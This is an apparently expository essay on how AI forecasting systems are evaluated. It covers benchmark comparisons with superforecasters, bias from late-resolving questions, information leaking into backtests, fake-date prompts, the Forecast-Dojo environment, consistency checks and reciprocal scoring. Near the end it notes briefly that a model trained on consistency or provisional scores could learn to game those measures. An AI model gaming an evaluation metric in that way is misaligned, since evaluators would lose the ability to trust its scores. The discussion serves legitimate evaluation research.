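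Dominus's analysis had little data on the market questions. Only 57 of the 90 in the human question set had an outcome by August 2026, two years later. To adjust for difficulty, the benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the same question. On this measure, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 (95% confidence interval 0.0016 to 0.0354) and Cassi beat it by 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403). The intervals overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from this data which of the two is better.

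The market score also partly measures how well a forecaster uses a price it has already seen. The question set includes the market's price from ten days before the due date. Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 of them did significantly worse than the market. Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

FutureEval has more recent human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a lead of about six points for the Pros to a similar lead for the bots. They do rule out a lead as large as the 20 points the Pros had in the second quarter of 2025. On a combined leaderboard of individual Pros and bots,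 Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

In the Metaculus Cup that ended on September 5, 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. No AI had won the Cup before. Jeffrey Liang, who made the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it. But the Cup has only about fifty questions a season, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, so luck has a large effect on the ranking, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. *Telling the Future* (2026), whose writer works with a competing AI company, calls such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

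The Cup placings are weaker evidence than the FutureEval comparison, but all three results suggest that the large human lead of 2025 has disappeared sooner than the organisers expected. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its Pros by mid-2027, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* projected that AI would match superforecasters in May 2027.

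All of this evidence concerns short horizons. The Metaculus results cover a few months at most. ForecastBench asks about dates up to ten years away, but a recent system's score can't include those answers yet. Dominus identifies Cassi's entry as "Cassi-2026-05-10", and May 10 fits the benchmark's two-week cycle. If Cassi made its forecasts that day, only the 7-day and 30-day dataset questions had come due when the Institute announced parity in July, and the 90-day questions came due in August. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still helps over periods of years. The article adds that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

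### What goes wrong during the wait

Developers often replace a model before its longer forecasts resolve. GPT-5 entered ForecastBench on August 31, 2025, and Bastani and colleagues expected to list it on October 20. Researchers were already using GPT-5.4 by April 2026, before GPT-5's one-year forecasts came due on August 31, 2026. Astral Codex Ten estimated in November 2026 that general models trail specialised forecasting systems by only about six months. If so, a specialised system's lead may have disappeared by the time its 180-day forecasts resolve.

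Correlation between questions is another problem. Suppose an evaluator compares two forecasters by the average difference between their scores, and the differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. Then n questions are only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, a Cup of 50 questions is worth about 14 independent ones, and the 297 questions in the spring FutureEval tournament are worth about 19. More questions of the same kind could never bring the total above 20. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, but questions about the same election or the same market can behave like this. Questions about AI progress are a current example. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated that progress every year, and that some experts regard the misses since 2022 as one big correlated failure. On that view, a hundred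 missed questions about AI would say little about a forecaster's skill elsewhere.

ForecastBench resolves dataset questions to the latest available figures, so a revision by the data provider can turn a Yes into a No after the program has scored it. The question about UK growth avoids this problem by specifying the first estimate. Recorded dates can also be later than the events. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) labels questions by the date on which Metaculus recorded a resolution or annulment, so forecast horizons measured from these records would include administrative delay.

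A badly written question can stay open after the outcome is known because people disagree about whether it counts. Using AI systems to write questions may make this worse. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in the company's trials, these systems wrote ambiguous resolution criteria and assumed that nonexistent data would be available.

Even for clear questions about the next day, the answer often isn't available on time. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment that trains forecasting agents on live events. At 20:00 each day, the system gives the agents questions whose answers should appear the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. At 20:30 the next day, programs written for each source look up the outcomes. If a source hasn't published a valid result, or a program can't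 match the result to the question, the system marks the question as unresolved and leaves it out of the scoring. On average, this happens to 35.65% of the questions.

Losing a third of the questions at random would mainly make the results noisier, but answers that arrive late may differ from those that arrive on time. If 30% of the retrieved outcomes are Yes, the share among all the questions could be anywhere from 19% (if every missing answer is No) to 55% (if every missing answer is Yes). The true share is probably well inside that range, but the retrieved answers alone aren't enough to locate it.

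### When early results reward the wrong forecaster

Missing outcomes are most harmful when one answer arrives sooner than the other. Suppose 30 of 100 questions of the form "Will X happen by day 90?" resolve to Yes, spread evenly over the period. The other 70 can't resolve to No until day 90, so on day 30 only 10 questions have resolved, all of them to Yes.

A crude forecaster who answers 0.3 to every question gets the overall frequency right, while one who always answers 0.9 is badly overconfident.

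| Forecast on every question | Brier score on day 30 (10 resolved) | Brier score on day 60 (20 resolved) | Brier score after day 90 (all resolved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

On day 30 the overconfident forecaster seems almost perfect. Waiting until day 60 doubles the number of outcomes but doesn't change either score, because the new outcomes are all Yes too. The ranking reverses only when the No answers arrive, but before then, someone watching the leaderboard would see the same result on twice as much data and might trust it more.

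Questions such as "will X last until day 90?" have the opposite bias. They resolve to No as soon as X ends, but can resolve to Yes only at the deadline. An early leaderboard would therefore favour forecasters who give low probabilities.

A platform that keeps adding questions has less of this bias because its older questions have had time to resolve. If it opened 100 of the "by day 90" questions every day, about 39% of the resolved questions would be Yes after 180 days and 33% after a year, compared with the true 30%. The forecaster who says 0.3 would be ahead by then. New benchmarks and newly entered models are most at risk because they have no old questions.

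Good Judgment describes a related problem on ForecastBench, where most of the resolved questions have short horizons and come from datasets. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by April three had dropped below them as more questions resolved. This could have happened even if the missing outcomes favoured neither Yes nor No, because a small early sample is noisy and measures only short-range accuracy.

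### When a delay is harmless

A delay doesn't bias the average score if it is unrelated to the outcome, the forecasts and anything else that affects the scores. Suppose the Yes and No answers in the 100-question example were equally likely to arrive by day 30, and about 10 of the 30 Yes answers and 23 of the 70 No answers had arrived. The two forecasters would score about 0.21 and 0.57, as on the full set, but with more noise.

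Computer scientists have studied this problem in systems that classify a stream of cases, such as fraud detectors. A bank may flag a payment today and find out weeks later whether it was fraudulent. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines "verification latency" as the time between a case's arrival and the arrival of its correct label. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) calls the latency null if the label arrives instantly, intermediate if it arrives after a finite wait, and extreme if it never arrives. A conditional question, such as how a new law would affect crime if it passed, has extreme latency if the condition fails.

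*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026, which also discusses 2026 work by Parreira and Prati) examines how late labels distort performance estimates. If the delay is unrelated to the case, the estimate is accurate but describes how the system performed some time ago. If the delay depends on the true answer, or if the system's own decisions determine which answers become visible, the estimate can be wrong. For instance, a lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan.

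Prati and de Faria propose counting each pending case provisionally, using the model's own probabilities in place of the answer. The resulting bias depends on how badly calibrated those probabilities are. In their experiments, this method recovered recall (the share of true cases that a system catches) on some real datasets, but it only partly corrected other measures.

The same method would be risky on a forecasting leaderboard, because it scores open questions using the forecaster's own probabilities, which can reward overconfidence. In the example, the forecaster who says 0.9 would expect a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on each of the 90 open questions. With the 10 resolved questions included, its day-30 average would be 0.08. The forecaster who says 0.3 would average 0.24, so the wrong forecaster would still be ahead.

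### Better ways to count missing outcomes

The simplest remedy is to set a scoring date in advance and hold back every answer until then. In the example, the evaluator would publish nothing about these questions before day 90, even those that resolved to Yes on day 3. ForecastBench's dataset questions work this way because each forecast has its own fixed date, but a platform can resolve its market questions early. Holding back answers also removes the incentive to lean towards whichever answer would be scored sooner, as in the earlier example of a forecaster who discounts later scores.

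An evaluator who can't wait that long can ask for the probability that X will happen by each of several dates. Suppose both forecasters expect their Yes answers to arrive evenly, so the first reports 0.1 for day 30 and the second reports 0.3. By then X has happened on 10 questions and hasn't happened on 90, so the evaluator can score all 100. The first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the second gets 0.13, so the better forecaster is already ahead 60 days before the deadline.

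Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival methods, which count an unfinished case as evidence that the event hasn't happened yet. In a forecasting test, three sets of the 100 questions might have opened 30, 60 and 90 days ago. If the 90-day set has just finished with 30 Yes and 70 No answers, and the 60-day and 30-day sets have so far produced 20 and 10 Yes answers, counting only resolved questions gives 60 Yes answers out of 130, or 46%.

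The survival calculation goes month by month, using every question that was still open when the month began:

- In the first month, X happened on 30 of 300 questions, so it failed to happen on 90%.
- In the second month, X happened on 20 of 180, leaving 88.9%.
- In the third month, X happened on 10 of 80, leaving 87.5%.

Multiplying the three gives 0.9 × 0.889 × 0.875 = 0.70, so the estimated chance of Yes by day 90 is 30%, which is correct. The method assumes that newer questions are as likely to end in Yes as older ones. It estimates how often events happen. To score the forecasts, an evaluator also needs forecasts for the intermediate dates or a model of when events occur.

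Weighting can help when answers are missing for known reasons. Suppose one website has published 90% of its results by the time FutureWorld looks them up, and another has published only 40%. The evaluator can multiply each score from the first site by 1/0.9 (about 1.1) and each score from the second by 1/0.4 (2.5). The slower site then counts for its proper share of the average, provided that lateness within each site is unrelated to the outcome.

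Ao, Chen and colleagues (*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, 2026) use such weights when an AI judge scores every case and people check only some of them. They prove that averaging the checked cases can stay biased no matter how many are checked, because the evaluator tends to check the doubtful ones. Weighting each checked case by the inverse of its probability of being checked removes the bias, and their method still works when the checks come back late.

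Ao and colleagues know these probabilities because their system decides which cases to check, but a forecasting platform has to estimate them from past delays. Giving extra weight to rare answers can't fix the day-30 problem, because a No answer has no chance of arriving by then.

### Forecasts that take years or decades

Researchers have scored human forecasts over much longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looks back at forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Superforecasters and subject specialists were about equally accurate overall, but those questions can't settle disagreements about the long-term risks to humanity, the tournament's main subject.

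The longest test is in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). The paper scores predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last predictions came due in 2022. The questions covered slow-moving matters, including which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would change.

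Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the shorter forecasts. The comparison between the two groups is more informative than their absolute scores, because when events are rare, a forecaster can get a good Brier score by always predicting little change. If 5% of the events happen, answering 0.05 every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about particular countries. The outcomes are also far from independent, since one event such as the collapse of the Soviet Union can redraw many borders at once.

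Astral Codex Ten calls the 25-year research the "lone bright spot" in long-range forecasting, but notes that it covers only human forecasters. No AI system has a comparable record. Researchers could avoid the wait by removing all knowledge of recent decades from a model and asking it to forecast them, but that would be a replayed test, not a live one. Among live tests, ForecastBench collected its first AI forecasts in July 2024, so its first three-year answers come due in July 2027 and its first ten-year answers in July 2034.

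## Replayed tests: asking about events already settled

In a replayed test, or backtest, the model forecasts as of a past date, say March 10, 2026, and is supposed to use only information from before then. Because the outcome is already known, a program can score the forecast at once. The evaluator can put the same question, as of the same date, to a model that comes out next year, which is impossible in a live test. But the model and its search tools may date from after March 10 and contain the answer.

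*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how later information can reach a forecast through the model's training, its search results or the choice of questions.

### How later information gets in

Language models learn from text that ends at a training cutoff, which most developers publish. If an event happened before the cutoff, the model may remember the outcome instead of forecasting it. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Llama 2-70B Zoom's September 2019 earnings call and asked what risks the company would face in 2020. The answer mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody had heard of when the call took place. Across many companies' calls from late 2019, "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Sarkar and Vafa also had a model pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates'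 biographies. In races with winning margins of 0.5% to 2%, which researchers usually treat as unpredictable, it was right 70–80% of the time.

Telling the model not to use later information didn't stop these leaks, and hiding names and dates isn't reliable either. Models still identified 70% of the firms from excerpts of their calls with company names removed.

Asking only about events after the cutoff is safer, but the published date doesn't guarantee that the model has no later information. One version of GPT-4o has an official cutoff of October 2023, and when Paleka and colleagues asked when Biden met Xi that year, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They don't count this as confirmed leakage, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October and the model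 could have guessed the day. A developer's standing instructions can also contain later facts. Those for Claude's chat service reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only events after the model's release, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff.

Search tools can reveal later information in two ways. Websites update old pages without changing the date. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January–September 2024, returned a page dated January 14 that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Search engines also rank old pages using what has since become important. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned an article on how the Electoral College works, although the date had no strong link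 to US politics until 2021. Even if all the text on every page was written before the cutoff date, the selection of pages can hint at what happened later.

Filtering out pages that contain later facts doesn't stop later events from influencing how the remaining pages are ranked. It can also inflate the model's score, because the original version of a deleted page might have misled the model. It is better to search a fixed archive of reliably dated articles, using simple word matching or a ranking model from before the forecast date, though the search results may be much worse.

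A model can also infer an answer from the fact that a question was included in the test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so an evaluator working in 2025 could include the question as already settled. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the evaluator is working in 2025 can rule out Yes, because that answer could not have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues found such problems in at least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi, Zhang and colleagues used and in at least 10% of another set, PROPHET. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

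The problem is worse when a program writes the questions afterwards from news reports, because news is mostly about things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly Yes. To test how well a model could guess answers from such clues, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on questions from this dataset and gave it no news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On yes-or-no questions from forecasting platforms, it was right only 55% of the time for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold, compared with 50% by chance.

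### Copied forecasts and lucky bets

A model can also do well without knowing any outcomes, by copying human forecasters. Since May 2023, Manifold users have been betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. A model that has read the market's page can repeat its probability, so a claim that the model "matches human forecasters" would be circular. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring only how much the model improves on it.

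They also warn against replaying a single period, because many of its questions may depend on the same hidden fact, such as who wins an election. Suppose one fair coin flip decides whether every event in a long series has a probability of 2/3 or every event has a probability of 1/3. Before the result is known, the honest forecast for each event is 1/2, which earns an average log score of −0.69. A forecaster who always says 2/3 earns −0.64 if the probability is 2/3 and −0.87 if it is 1/3. In a comparison of many models, the winner is therefore likely to be one whose overconfident forecasts happened to be right. Replaying from several dates helps, provided the election is undecided on only one of them.

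### Why better scores on older questions don't prove leakage

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried a version of this check where leakage should have been impossible. They compared five leading models' scores on older and newer ForecastBench questions, using only those that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Measured by Brier score relative to the crowd's, four of the five models did significantly better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061.

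These models couldn't have memorised the outcomes, but their training data was more relevant to events shortly after the cutoff than to events many months later. Training data that ends in August includes the candidates for a September election, but may not include those for an election the following June. This legitimate advantage, which Zhang and Stadie call recency, produces the same pattern as leakage.

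Equal scores on questions from before and after a model's cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage either. Zhang and Stadie prove that it's impossible to tell from forecasts and outcomes alone how much leakage has improved a score. If a model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range.

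### Measuring the leak

The evaluator therefore needs a comparison from outside the test. The cutoff date can provide one. Knowledge gained without leakage should fade gradually, so if a model's errors jump at the cutoff, leakage is a likely reason. A second model that has never seen the outcomes can also provide a comparison. Suppose the first model's Brier score worsens from 0.14 on older questions to 0.20 on newer ones, while the second model's worsens from 0.20 to 0.22. If recency helps both models equally, it explains 0.02 of the first model's change and leakage explains the other 0.04. The first model's leakage-adjusted score on the older questions is then 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18.

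This works only if the clean model benefits from recency as much as the model under test. Zhang and Stadie compared a Qwen model with GPT-5, which they had chosen for its similar profile, and found no significant leakage. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the honest forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the Brier score is (1 − w)² times what it would have been without the leak. If the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens, moving halfway gives 0.7, and the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. The distortion is greatest when the honest forecast would have been badly wrong.

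The researchers tested their methods by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They randomly assigned each of 988 forecasting questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 invented news reports. They then trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), except that the reports stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. Seeing the outcomes did not improve the Brier score on questions with no reports, but improved it by about 0.01 on those with one report, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. With 64 reports, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

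The cutoff method detected the leak but overestimated the gain from it. The jump was 0.052 for the leaked copy and 0.012 for the clean one, while the true average gain on the planted questions was 0.024. One reason for the overestimate is that 83% of the planted outcomes were No, so the leaked copy learned to favour No, which made its later forecasts worse and the jump larger. The method is therefore better at detecting a leak than at correcting a score for it.

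Zhang and Stadie found one clear signal among commercial and open-weight models. They found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) when they compared its replayed answers with forecasts that two related models had made live. A different comparison of four models, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. But it could reliably detect only jumps of 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so it could easily have missed a leak as large as the one from sixteen planted reports.

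### Fake dates and direct questions

Researchers often just tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, check whether this works. One of their prompts forbids knowledge from after May 15, 2002, gives the current date as May 15, 2005, supplies the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures, and asks for a forecast of the interest rate a year later. A second prompt keeps the figures and the ban but gives the date as February 2030. A model that obeys the ban should give similar forecasts in both cases, because it can use only the supplied figures and its general economic knowledge.

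Eliseev and Seleznev ran each prompt 100 times for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, asking for interest rates, inflation and growth. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test for all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The gaps were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models usually identified the start of a recession when the prompt stated the real date, but emphasised inflation more when it stated the fake one.

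This shows that the instruction doesn't work reliably, but it doesn't prove that the models used the outcomes. A model that recognises the 2008 recession from events in 2007 has broken a ban that starts in 2005, but it hasn't necessarily used information from after the forecast date. The models also failed a second test, in which the ban starts on the real forecast date, but background knowledge from before that date can explain a difference there. In at least one clear case of leakage, Qwen3 gave an answer set in August 2008 that cited the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

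Models may also respond to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev tested this by moving the ban close to the models' release and trying forecast dates up to 2035. Most of the differences were much smaller, although some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test whether a model remembers past share price moves. They give Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and its recall score is the total probability it gives to "up" and "down". In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose about 318% in a day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the name, symbol and date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Average recall scores were well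 above zero for the years before the model's December 2023 cutoff and close to zero in 2024.

The next test is whether recall makes the model's forecasts look better. Before the cutoff, rating a headline one step more favourably went with a 0.21% higher next-day return. This effect was about a third larger when the recall score was one standard deviation higher. The increase disappeared after the cutoff, as expected if memory was the cause, but recall scores hardly vary in that period, so the test had little chance of finding an effect. The recall answers themselves are stronger evidence, because they predicted returns before the cutoff even though the model was shown no headline.

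### Forecast-Dojo, from archive to score

*Forecast-Dojo*, published in September 2026, guards against most of these problems. Its archive holds 18.8 million news articles from March 2025 to May 2026. About 59% are dated by publication, 28% by last modification and 13% by when a web crawler collected them. Before ranking articles, the search tool removes those dated after the forecast day. The ranking model dates from 2025, so it can't have learned which articles would matter for the evaluation questions, which cover March to May 2026.

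The questions come from the prediction market Polymarket. Of 13,920 candidates for evaluation, 7,590 lasted at least eight days and 423 of those had enough regular trading. Further filters reduced these to 230. For the last of these filters, Claude Opus 4.6 read the most relevant articles for each question and judged whether they held enough evidence for a forecast and whether any gave away the result. (Another 1,338 earlier events are for training, and ALPHABET trains on Forecast-Dojo.)

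One filter uses the outcome, which can bias the comparison with the market. It removes some of the market's best forecasts, those where the average probability for the actual outcome was above about 95%, but it can keep events where the market's probability was equally high for the wrong outcome. The effect is probably modest, because the step that includes this filter removed only 45 of 423 events.

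The number of forecast dates for each event is roughly the square root of the number of eligible days, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. For an event with 36 eligible days, the program divides the period into six equal parts and picks one day from each, favouring days when the market moved or there was a lot of news. It leaves out the last two days before closing, when reports might already reveal the result. Every model gets the same dates, unlike in FutureSim, a related environment where agents decide how to move through time.

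On each date, the agent can search the archive, read articles and run code before it submits its probabilities. The environment keeps the outcome hidden until it scores the forecast. The agent starts again on the next date, either from scratch or with a notebook of its earlier conclusions. Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all the possible answers and runs from 0 to 2.

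| Forecaster | No search | Search | Search and notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 0.605 |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 0.632 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Polymarket | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Search improved the scores of all twelve models tested, but none matched the market, which may have reflected information that isn't in the archive. The market's score also improved more as events unfolded, falling from 0.597 in the first third of the forecast dates to 0.438 in the last third. The average for models with search but no notebook fell from 0.670 to 0.606.

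The scores without search also give a rough check for memorised outcomes. On average, the twelve models did about as well as assigning equal probabilities to every outcome, which suggests that most of them had memorised little. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cutoff of February 16, 2026 was two weeks before the evaluation period began, did much better. The reason could be more recent knowledge or leaked outcomes, and Zhang and Stadie's proof implies that which one it was can't be determined from the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 has a January cutoff but was released in May, so most of the test fails the stricter rule of using only events after a model's release.

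### Models trained only on old text

In a replayed test without leakage, a model can't forecast further ahead than the time since its cutoff. In October 2026, that limit is about ten months for GPT-5.5. It is three years for the version of GPT-4o with the October 2023 cutoff, but that model is long out of date. Paleka and colleagues say the usable period is shrinking because developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. If developers start updating models continuously, it may become impossible to run replayed tests on them without leakage.

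Training a model only on text from before a chosen date would remove this limit. Researchers could train one on text up to 2010 and immediately score its forecasts for 2011, 2015 and 2020. Several families of such models exist. Sarkar and Vafa point to StoriesLM, and Gao and colleagues also cite DatedGPT and a "Point-in-Time" model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens.

In principle, these models allow fair tests over many years, but training them only on old text isn't enough. Sarkar and Vafa point out that the choice of text can leak information too, for instance if an archive of old financial news covers only companies that still exist. Any later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would also have to avoid modern material.

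The main drawback of year-limited models is that they are less capable. According to Eliseev and Seleznev, the ones they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern language models. The 4-billion-parameter model is about a hundredth the size of Qwen3.5-397B, which is well behind the leaders on Forecast-Dojo. Even a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on modern text, using search but before any forecasting practice, scored 0.924 on Forecast-Dojo, worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. A ten-year test of a still smaller model might therefore measure the weakness of small models more than the difficulty of long-range forecasting.

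Zhang and Stadie make a related objection to using such a model as the clean comparison for a current one. Its training would have to end before every question in the test, so it would be too outdated to stand in for the current model.

Old-text models are more useful when compared with each other. A series with cutoffs in successive years could show how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon grows from one year to ten, and whether the pattern holds from different starting points. With a single starting point, one financial crisis or pandemic could determine most of the results.

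## Scores given before the truth is known

Live and replayed tests are little use for questions about 2050, or about how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. So evaluators have tried scoring things they can observe today, such as whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, whether other forecasters agree with them, or whether the reasoning looks sound.

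A provisional score of this kind may rank today's models correctly because better models happen to score higher on it, but stop doing so once developers train models to maximise it. A high correlation with final scores is therefore a better reason to compare models by their provisional scores than to train them on those scores.

### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Will the incumbent win?" and, when asked separately, 0.5 to "Will the incumbent fail to win?" Exactly one answer will be yes, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. Replacing them with 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total Brier score for the two questions from 0.41 to 0.405 if the incumbent wins, and from 0.61 to 0.605 otherwise. The original pair scores worse either way, so an evaluator can mark it down before the election.

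Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure such faults by treating the model's probabilities as prices at which it has to trade. If the prices are inconsistent, a trader can make a profit whatever the outcome, and the inconsistency score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. When a model gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, and trades pay according to the log score, this profit is

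−2·log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 where the two should total 1, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which is the paper's threshold for failing a check. This profit is the penalty, and it is larger when a probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the correct total by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.057.

The paper has ten such rules. For example, a reworded question should get the same probability, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. Under the conditional check, if a model gives a recession a probability of 0.5, and gives a rate cut a probability of 0.4 if there is a recession, it should give a probability of 0.2 to both happening.

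Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent models are also accurate, using forecasters built on eight models from 2024. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 questions written by a program from news articles, all with known outcomes. The table gives the correlation between the inconsistency score and the Brier score, so a high number means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

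| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Event and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| At least one of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlation for the simplest check, on an event and its negation, had the wrong sign on the news questions. The paper acknowledges that general ability also explains some of the correlation. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam unrelated to forecasting correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all ten checks.

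A useless forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question still passes seven of the ten checks. The three it fails include both conditional checks, which may be one reason those checks are more informative. A forecaster with coherent but false beliefs can pass all ten. If it gives the incumbent a 0.99 chance of winning on thin evidence, it only has to give a 0.01 chance of not winning and keep its other answers consistent with these.

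Consistency checks can expose a guess that depends on the wording of the question. OpenAI's o1-mini showed this weakness when it failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. The checks don't reward persuasive writing, because they use only the model's numerical answers, but they also can't discourage a premature guess that the model makes consistently.

Paleka and colleagues also tried using consistency to improve forecasts. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the guaranteed profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve on the other checks or in accuracy. They warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to game the measure. They also provide 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so evaluators can eventually test whether the correlation holds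 over several years.

### Forecasting the other forecasters

Consistency checks compare a forecaster's answers only with each other, but Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, compare them with other people's answers. They recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two independent groups, and reward each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to do careful, honest work, the best way to predict its answer is to look for the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning an answer people converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

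Forecasters could also converge on a bad answer. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer.

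The lazy equilibria disappear if one forecaster always does the serious work and the others know it, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone expects careful researchers to reach the same number. But even then the method rewards the number that careful researchers would reach, which is wrong if they all rely on the same flawed data. A forecaster who notices the flaw might believe the probability is 0.3 but expect the other group's median to be 0.6. Reporting 0.3 would give an expected squared error of at least 0.09 against that median, so the forecaster would expect to score better by reporting 0.6.

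Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may copy a bias they expect the other group to have, or ignore information that group lacks. They recommend using forecasters with a record of good calibration, and large teams that share what they find. If 50 people on the other team search independently, and each has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.5%. The searches wouldn't be independent if everyone used the same search engine.

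In a randomised study, people under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with no accuracy incentive. In another study, highly accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. This produced a ranking of the policies during the pandemic, when nobody could observe the outcome of each one.

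The method is less promising for language models than for these human forecasters. Two copies of one model would agree almost perfectly, even on their mistakes, and different models are trained on much of the same text. If the other models are overconfident, reciprocal scoring rewards a model for predicting that and being overconfident too.

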